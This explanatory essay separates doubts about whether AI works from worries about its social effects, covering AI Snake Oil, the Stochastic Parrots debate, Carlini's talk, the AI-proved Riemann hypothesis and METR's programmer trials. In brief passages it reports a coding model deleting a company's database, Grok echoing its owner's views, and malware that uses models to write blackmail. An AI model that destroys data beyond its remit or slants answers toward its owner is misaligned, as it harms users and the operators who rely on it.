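# Worries about AI's effects on society, and how they differ from doubts that AI works

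## Two kinds of objection to AI

Some people object to artificial intelligence (AI) because they doubt that it works, while others accept that it works and worry about its effects. For example, many companies now use large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write software. Some critics say that these models write bad code, with faults that somebody else has to find and repair. Others say that the models write good code, so companies will hire fewer programmers. If the models write better code, that answers the complaint about faults but adds to the worry about hiring.

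The complaint about bad code is a performance objection, meaning that AI does not do a task well enough. A sufficiently better model would resolve it. The complaint about hiring is a social-effect concern, a worry about what widespread use of AI does to people and institutions. A better model may not resolve this kind of concern and may even strengthen it. One person can hold both views, since AI may do some tasks badly and others well enough to replace somebody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 independent experts, separates risks in much the same way. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report classes fabricated information and incorrect code as malfunctions, and labour market disruption and risks to human autonomy as systemic risks.

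### The grid of what works and what harms

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, place applications of AI on a grid. The authors are computer scientists at Princeton University, and by "snake oil" they mean AI that does not work as advertised and probably cannot. One axis of the grid is how well an application works, running from "as claimed" through "overhyped" to "not at all". The other is whether it does harm. Reduced to its corners, the grid has four cells:

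| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | Autocomplete | Facial recognition for mass surveillance |
| **Does not work** | A chatbot that knows only about five jokes | Software that scores job applicants from a short video |

The joke example comes from Carlini (2025), *Are large language models worth it?*, a talk by an Anthropic researcher who borrows the grid. The other three examples are Narayanan and Kapoor's.

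Software that scores job applicants on video does harm because it doesn't work. Companies sell employers tools that rate an applicant's personality from the body language and speech patterns in a clip of about thirty seconds. In his 2019 slides *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan called one such product "essentially an elaborate random number generator". In a talk titled *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan (2025) described how a journalist had since tested this kind of software by uploading copies of a single video, and found that adding a bookshelf to the background radically changed the score. An applicant can therefore be rejected for reasons unrelated to the job. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe an 85-year-old American patient who, according to a prediction tool, would be ready to leave care after seventeen days. Her insurer stopped paying at that point, although she was still in severe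 pain and could not push a walker without help.

Facial recognition can do harm because it works. In the CXOTalk interview *AI Snake Oil Exposed*, Narayanan said that its accuracy is a bigger worry than its mistakes. He said that authoritarian governments want a system that can pick one face out of a large crowd, and that China and Russia have used the technology for surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor's book gives an example from insurance. In 2013, Allstate proposed an AI pricing tool for the US state of Maryland that would have raised some customers' rates steeply, and people over 62 were heavily overrepresented among them. The tool would probably have achieved its purpose of bringing in more money, but Maryland rejected it as discriminatory.

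The same technology can draw both kinds of objection. *AI Snake Oil* covers the false arrests of six Black people after errors by facial recognition tools, according to the book's entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Those arrests are an argument for making facial recognition more accurate, but the worry about mass surveillance is an argument against doing so. Saying only that facial recognition is harmful therefore leaves unclear whether greater accuracy would be an improvement.

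### Would a better model answer the objection?

The grid describes an application as it is today, but models change quickly. It is more useful to ask whether a better model would weaken a particular objection, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

Better technology would help with cheating detectors, which teachers use to spot homework that students wrote with AI. Narayanan complained in the 2025 talk that these detectors do not work and tend to flag students who are not native English speakers. An accurate detector would remove most of that complaint. He put self-driving car accidents in the same class, as an engineering problem that people will eventually solve.

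Better AI cannot settle every dispute over content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform removes. In *AI Snake Oil*, an interview by Hendrix (2024), Narayanan recalled the outcry when Facebook took down the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Facebook's policy staff had discussed the photograph, decided that it should not stay up, and put it in the training materials for moderators, though many people assumed that a clumsy automated filter had removed it simply because it showed nudity. A filter that applied Facebook's policy perfectly would also have removed it. The dispute was about what Facebook should allow, which better image recognition would not have resolved.

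The second kind of objection grows stronger as models improve. It includes worries about programmers' jobs and mass surveillance. Carlini gives a less obvious example, the price of electricity near data centres. He expects this to "get worse if LLMs get even better", because companies with more valuable models will pay more for power and neighbours will have to match the price.

Some criticisms of AI combine both kinds of objection. Many American courts use software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, and judges consult the estimate when they decide whom to hold in jail before trial. Researchers grade such tools by AUC, the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not, so guessing would score 50%. Narayanan puts the best figures below 70%, and he doubts that any model could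 do much better, since nobody knows who will commit a crime in the future. Perfect accuracy would answer that objection, but not his other one, that it is wrong to jail people for what they are predicted to do.

The question is also harder to apply to people who are weighing harms against benefits. White, in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, grants that AI tools are handy for some things but doubts that a "kind of useful" tool justifies the harm of making it. A better model would not reduce the harm White describes, but it would increase the benefits.

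The better-model question does not sort one prominent objection. AI companies train their models on the work of writers, photographers and artists, "generally without consent, credit, or compensation", in the words of the *Exercises and discussion prompts* that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote to accompany their book. A better model would not answer this objection, but the objection is not about the effects of using AI either. If copying the work was wrong, it was wrong before anyone used the finished model, and it would still be wrong if nobody ever did. Payment, a licence or a change in the law might answer the objection. Narayanan told CXOTalk that letting artists opt out does little for them, because a company that loses one artist's pictures still has those of millions of others, and that there is a case for collective bargaining instead. The objection becomes a social-effect concern only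 when artists add that the models will take their customers, and then the better-model question applies again.

### Why social effects are harder to predict than performance

Someone can check a performance objection by giving the model the task and marking the result. Doing this well takes care, but it is possible as soon as the model is available. Concerns about social effects are harder to check because they are usually about something that has not happened yet or has only begun, and no trial reproduces a whole labour market or an election.

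The best-known account of the difficulty, *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980), predates modern AI. It starts from the premise that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harm is coming and can still change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody can foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. The difficulty of changing it is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, points out that once a technology is in wide use, there are firms and users with an interest in keeping it as it is.

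Industrial countries have cut air pollution and made flying very safe, so the dilemma is wrong if it means that no technology can be controlled. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the successes against pollution to the kind of harm involved. A new engine or factory process may be unfamiliar, but its fumes follow known chemistry, so regulators can work out the danger without understanding everything about the machine. According to the article, control is much harder when the harm depends on how people respond. Even in the simple case of fuel economy, more efficient cars make each mile cheaper, so people drive more and up to a third of the fuel saving disappears. Responses matter most for technologies that give people a general capability with many possible uses, as large language models do.

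Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless either, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) notes. His book proposed relying less on prediction and keeping technologies flexible, so that mistakes are easy to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar bind for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI's risks arrives more slowly than new abilities do, so a government that waits for it leaves people exposed. Acting early is also risky, according to the report, because an ineffective rule can become entrenched just as a technology can.

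Some of the ignorance about AI's effects begins with the models themselves. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) made this case from within Anthropic, then a young company. During training, developers track loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Loss falls very regularly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The relation is a power law, meaning that loss is roughly proportional to the amount of computing raised to a small negative power. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this gives a straight line that holds over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate the loss it will reach with a given budget before spending the money.

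The company cannot predict from loss what the model will be able to do. Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where the average for a season is much easier to predict than any single day. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and addition is a tiny part of it, so the skill can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. Scoring may explain some of the abruptness, since an answer with two of its three digits right counts as wrong. That would make the jump less mysterious, but it still could not have been predicted from the loss curve alone.

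Their argument about uses is stronger, because it does not depend on jumps. People can type anything into a language model, and developers cannot test everything that people might type. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-play, and players soon found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any subject, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues also ran an experiment on a use they oppose. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County in Florida and had the models predict who would reoffend, a task nobody had designed them for. As the models grew, both their accuracy and their bias approached those of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that courts use. They wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that AI is predictable enough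 to attract investment but unpredictable in ways that make its consequences hard to anticipate. In Collingridge's terms, people fund and adopt the technology before they know its effects.

Even if a company knew exactly what its next model could do, the social effects would still depend on employers, voters and governments. Employers may respond slowly. Factories had electric motors for years before the gains showed up, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) attributes some of the delay to the time managers needed to recognise what had to change and then change it. The response may also reverse direction. In a theoretical model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms at first shrink as AI improves, because one manager with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools) can do more. Once AI becomes good enough at coordination, there can be a sudden shift towards a single giant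 AI firm. This result comes from mathematics, not observation, but it is a reason not to assume that early trends will continue.

Experts can also agree about how capable AI will be in 2030 and still expect quite different economies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey described by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 members of the public. The experts' disagreement about the economy came mostly from differing beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from differing beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

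A forecast may also leave out an effect. Economists usually estimate how much AI speeds up each task and add up the savings. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this method cannot account for a slow decline in what a society collectively knows, because it treats AI as a one-time change in how firms produce things.

The last difficulty is that people act on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a proposal to use AI to predict how long patients would live after a kidney transplant and give priority to those expected to live longest. This would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since kidney failure at a younger age would have improved their chances of a transplant. Patients and doctors helped plan the system, and the planners dropped the idea after the problem came to light. Governments also act on forecasts. No state can yet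 monitor all its citizens in real time and score their behaviour, but *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) notes that speculation about such systems was enough for the European Union to consider banning its member governments from using them. Workers and employers react too. The 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists may have put some young doctors off the specialty, and a company that expects AI to do junior work next year may stop hiring juniors now.

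This makes forecasts of social effects hard to judge afterwards. If the predicted harm does not occur, the forecaster may have been wrong, or people may have heeded the warning and prevented it. The forecast may also have helped to cause a harm that does occur. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* recommends setting out scenarios alongside single predictions and phrasing each forecast as "if this happens, then that will follow". Readers can at least check such a forecast fairly, because they can see whether its condition was met.

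### Four categories of concern

Most social-effect concerns about AI belong to one of four categories: labour, concentration of power, information quality and unsustainable deployment.

The labour argument is that if AI does a task well and cheaply, employers will want fewer people to do it or will pay them less. New kinds of work may appear later, but people who lose the old work are worse off in the meantime, and beginners may never get the experience that senior jobs require.

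Concentration of power means that a small group gains control over decisions that used to need the agreement or work of many people. Rulers and company owners have always depended on staff who could refuse an order. The worry is that they will need those staff less as AI takes over the work.

The argument about information quality is that AI could damage the news, reference works and public discussion that people rely on to learn things and to decide how to vote. AI could make persuasive falsehoods easier to produce. Even accurate AI could do damage by drawing readers away from the people who produce reliable information.

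AI deployment is unsustainable when it consumes a resource it depends on, such as capital, electricity or volunteers' time, faster than that resource is replaced. The people using the AI often do not bear the loss, so they have little reason to slow down before the supply runs short.

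## What AI's critics say they object to

Critics of AI often question how well it works and worry about its effects on society at the same time, and people who reply to them often address only one of the two. This happened to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper that gave AI scepticism its best-known phrase. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, wrote it with two colleagues and asked whether language models were becoming too big. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it, and she left the company in the dispute that followed. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

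### Stochastic parrots

The paper's central claim about what language models lack is that a model learns from text alone which words tend to go together, so it produces plausible language "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a stochastic parrot repeats combinations of words without knowing what they are about. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also argued that text from the internet is unrepresentative, however much of it a company collects. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make the text even less representative. One widely used filter dropped every page that contained a word from a list of about 400 obscenities, which removed many pages by gay and transgender people. Models pick up the prejudices in the remaining text, and they do not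 update when social attitudes change.

The other claims are about the effects of building and using the models. Training them takes a lot of energy. The paper cited an estimate that developing one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year, though Google engineers later calculated that the figure for that model was far lower. According to the paper, people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, would suffer some of the climate damage from English-language models while nobody built comparable ones for their language. Money and researchers' time would go to ever larger models instead of other approaches. Extremists could use the models to fill message boards with realistic conversation and attract recruits, and this danger grows as models write better.

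Some of the dangers in the paper depend on both a weakness in the model and how people respond to it. Readers assume a thought lies behind fluent text, so they trust it more than they should. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Better software would have prevented that arrest, but the police also had to believe the translation, and people may check translations less as the software improves.

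The paper's claim about meaning can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, a system that learns only from text has no access to what the words refer to. No test score can refute that, because it is not a claim about what the system can do. Many people instead took the phrase "stochastic parrots" as a forecast that such models would stay bad at anything that requires understanding, and that forecast was wrong. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the phrase as a joke at the expense of people who had believed it. He added an explanation because many readers thought he was belittling the models. The proof he was writing about does not refute the paper's claims about energy, unrepresentative data or extremists.

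### Newton's two camps

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer. One camp holds that AI "is fake and sucks", and the other that it is "real and dangerous". He associated the dismissive view with outsiders who post about AI online, and the worried view, which he shared, with people who build or study it.

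As Newton reconstructs it, the dismissive argument is that language models predict text and do not understand concepts as people do, so they cannot become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. On this view, making the models bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, and this limit is permanent. The products will never be good enough for most people to pay for, so the companies will not recover what they have spent. Newton thought that many sceptics also concluded, but rarely said, that language models would soon disappear like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market had collapsed.

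Newton offered three kinds of evidence against this. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. Technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure the following year. He also listed things AI did in 2024, such as halving an Australian bank's customer losses from scams, reproducing the lost voice of a patient with motor neurone disease and helping to piece together the epic of Gilgamesh. The spending is the weakest evidence because, as he admitted, investors sometimes get a whole sector wrong. His evidence that AI is dangerous was thinner than his evidence that it is used. Amazon's head of security had told the *Wall Street Journal* that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months, but that figure does not separate the attacks that used AI from those that did not.

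Newton complained mainly that sceptics were "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while engineers raised the ceiling. His chief example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered absurdly but GPT-4 later got right. He told Newton that companies train new models on the examples critics publish, and that the models still fail on slight variations. This is a fair objection to any single example, but it gets weaker each time a critic has to find a harder one. Aaronson made a similar complaint in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) about people who say nobody ever doubted AI's latest achievement and then name another that would change their minds.

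### What the sceptics replied

Marcus answered within a day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He called Newton's division a false dichotomy, because a weak system can still be dangerous. An AI that is blind to facts is well suited to propaganda, and an army could choose its targets with one that makes things up. Marcus said that AI is real, that language models are "wildly overrated", and that they are already dangerous despite their limits. He agreed with Newton that governments should prepare for much more capable AI, even if there was only a 5% chance that he was wrong about progress slowing down.

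He also complained that Newton conflated AI with generative AI, which produces text and images. Some of the achievements on Newton's list may have come from specialised systems with no chatbot in them. If so, they are little help in judging whether companies were right to bet hundreds of billions of dollars on language models.

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, added an example of what happens when people don't ask whether something works. ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and utility poles to tell police where a gun has gone off. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf recalls that the *New York Times* covered it in 2012 partly as a privacy problem, since the sensors had recorded an argument in the street. That worry was based on the assumption that the system worked. In 2024 the newspaper reported on an audit that found ShotSpotter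 wasted New York officers' time. According to Karpf, police departments had by then spent millions on it, failed to solve crimes and harassed a lot of Black people. A better detector would remove this objection, but the harm came from governments buying the product because they assumed it would improve.

Karpf conceded that sceptics had kept underestimating AI, but its promoters had also kept overestimating it. He proposed being less forgiving of wrong forecasts the more powerful the forecaster is. A founder with no customers does little harm by being wrong. But Karpf thinks Elon Musk was trying to block a public project when he promised a transport system that would make high-speed rail pointless. The rule is a sensible way to decide whom to scrutinise, though it doesn't help to decide which forecast is right.

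Benjamin Riley, an education writer who calls himself an AI sceptic, objected that Newton had mistaken one part of the movement for the whole. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), Riley sorted sceptics into nine groups, the last containing only Marcus. The right-hand column below applies the distinction between performance and social effects, which Riley did not use.

| Riley's group | What it holds | Kind of objection |
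|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Language models match patterns well but reason and generalise poorly | Performance |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Reproducing the surface of language is not the same as understanding it | Performance |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Art expresses something human, which AI can only mimic | Mostly social effect |
| Education sceptics | Products overpromise, and students use AI to avoid thinking | Both |
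| Scholars around DAIR, the institute Gebru founded | Powerful companies use AI in ways that harm people with less power | Social effect |
| "Neo-Luddites" | The business model is bad, and so is the impact on workers | Both |
| Sceptics of AI doom, including Narayanan and Kapoor | AI is useful and sometimes harmful, but it won't kill everyone | Both |
| Technical sceptics | People should learn how the models work and where they fail | Performance |
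| Gary Marcus | Scientific, economic and cultural criticisms together | Both |

Riley considered whether each of the first eight groups thinks AI is fake or that it sucks. Riley's answer was "no" for seven groups and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites, who include the journalist Ed Zitron. "Fake" is the wrong word for what education sceptics object to, for example, because students would not be tempted to hand in AI essays if AI could not write passable ones.

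Max Read, who writes the newsletter *Read Max*, asked early in 2025 whom Newton and like-minded columnists were answering. He pointed out that Newton named Marcus but admitted that Marcus does not quite say AI is fake. Read concluded that the real target was a dismissive mood on social media. He found that mood annoying too, and granted that AI had become much more reliable since 2022. He objected instead to the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which has no agreed definition. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it by profits of about $100 billion. Read's deeper complaint was that the term makes people wait for a single moment after which everything changes. He argued that AI's effects depend on existing institutions and are already under way.

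"AI cannot do this" and "AI can do this, and that is dangerous" are separate claims that need separate evidence, so Newton was right to distinguish them. But he could not divide the critics in the same way, because most of those he had in mind make both claims, about different tasks. His claim that scepticism is comforting is also wrong, since Marcus was calling for a global treaty on AI. Newton was right, however, about whether AI was nearing a ceiling. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, his second reply, Marcus argued that adding data and computing power was bringing diminishing returns, and cited a new Google model that had scored 35.1 on a test where its predecessor scored 34.3. He had also written that nobody had come close to solving several of AI's weaknesses, including mathematical reasoning. Less than two years later, AI was solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

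### Critics who accept that AI works

In a talk he gave in October 2025 and published in longer form the next month, Carlini mostly discussed harms that arise because language models work. He told readers that he works for Anthropic and gains financially if the models succeed, and that he would not work there if he thought the models did more harm than good. One would expect someone with his interests to list milder harms, which makes his list more credible.

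One of Carlini's examples is blackmail. Criminals who break into a computer usually lock every file and demand a ransom. A language model can instead read all the files, find out that the owner is having an affair or lied on a job application, and write a threat based on what it found. Carlini says that recent malware has begun to do this. A human criminal could do each step, but nobody could afford to pay people to read every victim's files. Staff costs have also limited surveillance, and he expects governments to use models to watch far more people than before.

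Carlini also worries about control over what people read. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, searched for Musk's opinion when users asked about Israel and Palestine, and then repeated it. Its developers said this was unintended and they had fixed it. A company could do the same on purpose to hundreds of millions of readers. On jobs, Carlini thinks AI is less likely to eliminate whole professions than to do 90% of the work in many of them, with companies dismissing 90% of the staff. He offers no data for the 90% figures and says he does not know how to think about economics.

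Some of the harms in Carlini's talk are failures that a better model might not have caused. He mentions a coding model that deleted a company's database, and lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged people to kill themselves. He declined to say whether language models are worth it, though he thinks there is a good chance they will be.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the database Redis, has no such tie to an AI company. In January 2026 he wrote on his blog, antirez, that he does not want AI to succeed economically but that "AI is going to change programming forever". He thought that for most projects, writing the code yourself no longer made sense except for fun. He described four jobs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had done in hours instead of weeks. In one, he gave it the design document for changes he had already made to Redis, and it reproduced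 his work in about twenty minutes. In another, it took five minutes to write a 700-line program that ran a small language model only 15% slower than the standard software did.

These are one expert's reports about work he chose himself, and METR's trial of AI help for programmers showed that people can misjudge how much time it saves them. Sanfilippo also says that the models do best on self-contained work and need someone who can describe the problem well. But he was judging code he knew, and for the Redis changes he could compare the result with his own.

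Sanfilippo's fears follow from the success he describes. He did not know whether companies would use the extra capacity to build more or keep fewer programmers to save on wages. He wanted voters to elect governments that would support people who lose their jobs. He also feared that a few companies would control the technology. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were keeping the market competitive, especially those from China, but he saw no guarantee that this would last. He felt "great" that companies had trained models on his code, because he had always wanted to spread knowledge of programming. Many writers and artists object to this use of their work, so critics can share his worry about jobs and still disagree with him about consent.

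### The mathematicians' objection

In September 2026, some of the world's leading mathematicians accepted that AI could do the hardest part of their work but still objected. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the dispute this set off over how to divide the credit between people and the machine. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that one of them, Terence Tao, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

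The medallists wrote that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They objected that solving problems is only a means to understanding. When a person solves a famous problem, other mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students can learn it from a textbook. That process produces new methods and people who can use them. The medallists feared that companies treating famous problems as a benchmark would produce true-or-false answers faster than anyone could absorb them. They also complained that companies rush to announce results without properly citing the earlier work that the solutions depend on.

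Henry Cohn, a mathematician, argued in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that getting answers from a machine is not enough, because people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, described what he learned from a failed attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. He made no progress on the theorem, but he discovered a general rule about powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

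The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later closely fits the medallists' description. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can be from its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), he did not publish a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

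Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from earlier steps. Mathematicians who trust the kernel need to confirm only that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, reports compiling all 175,187 files and finding that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also found no errors.

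The hypothesis is therefore true, but these checks do not show why. Rubinstein began writing a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. The guide reduced the argument to thirteen intermediate claims but did not fully prove any of them, so readers still had to rely on the Lean code for those proofs. Torres reports that Tao placed the proof at the least "digested" end of a range, with proofs people can read at the other end.

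OpenAI's results from October had raised the same difficulty. The company released more than 370 at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, tried to read the proof and said it was "impossible to read it without AI help", as her husband, Aaronson, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

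AI companies and their defenders have a good case too. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold outright, whether or not anyone understands its proof. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen also compared famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once attracted great minds and large prizes and which satellites now do for everyone.

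M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose response appeared beside Nguyen's, agreed that understanding matters but blamed mathematicians for neglecting it. Universities judge young researchers by their lists of papers, he argued, so it is strange to "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at producing results. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but said that many mathematicians, himself included, want above all to solve problems and regard understanding as the means. He did not want to tell them that they had the wrong temperament.

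A better model would resolve part of the medallists' objection, because the unreadable proofs are a performance problem. On 25 November a shortened Lean proof of about 76,000 lines appeared, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. It is easier to study, and future models may also write clear explanations. But better models would not give students a reason to struggle with problems that a machine can solve at once. If people become mathematicians through that struggle, better models make the loss worse.

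De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they reserve the word "proof" for an argument that people can share and learn from. Alpöge's code is not a proof by that definition, but the definition doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and thought that current AI could not have done it alone. He has long favoured hybrids of language models and other kinds of software, and a language model that works with a proof checker is arguably such a hybrid.

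The proof alarmed other critics because of what might come next. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI good at anything that people can test, including building better AI. He added that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

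Which effects people worry about depends largely on expectations like these. Carlini said that if he knew models were about to stop improving, he would advise researchers not to work on the more speculative risks. Anthropic compared its employees' expectations with those of American adults in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). The two groups, polled in August before the Navier-Stokes and Riemann results, largely agreed on what AI could already do. But 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The employees have a closer view of research in progress, but they also have a financial interest in its success.

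## METR's trial of AI help for programmers, and its failed repeat

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found in a trial that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The finding supports an objection purely about performance, which tools that saved time would fully answer. METR began repeating the trial with newer tools in August 2025, but the repeat failed, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

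### The 2025 trial

Most earlier studies had found that AI helps programmers. In one, programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with it. That task is unlike most programming, and models' training data probably includes many such servers. Other studies counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) instead timed programmers on their real work.

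METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

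Becker and colleagues estimated that tasks took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also gave details of the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted a cut of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. Even after the slowdown, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Yet they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether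 or not they could use AI.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why the work felt faster even though it was slower.

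Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five of them:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
- They already knew the code very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

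They found evidence against six others, including cheating and the use of outdated models. With only 16 developers, they regarded this analysis as suggestive.

Three of the five causes depend on the kind of project, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to programmers in general. They thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that more reliable models could speed up even the developers in the trial. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already write the core of many solutions on some of the same projects, though they usually left out required tests or documentation.

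### The repeat

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported what had happened to the second trial. In that trial, 57 developers, including ten from the original group, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The new recruits' projects were more varied, and some were smaller and younger.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
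|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the repeat would not have established a speedup even if the data had been sound. Bowley (2026) complained in *METR's developer productivity research* that people online had nevertheless begun to describe the repeat as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, and METR called the data unreliable.

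The main reason was that developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

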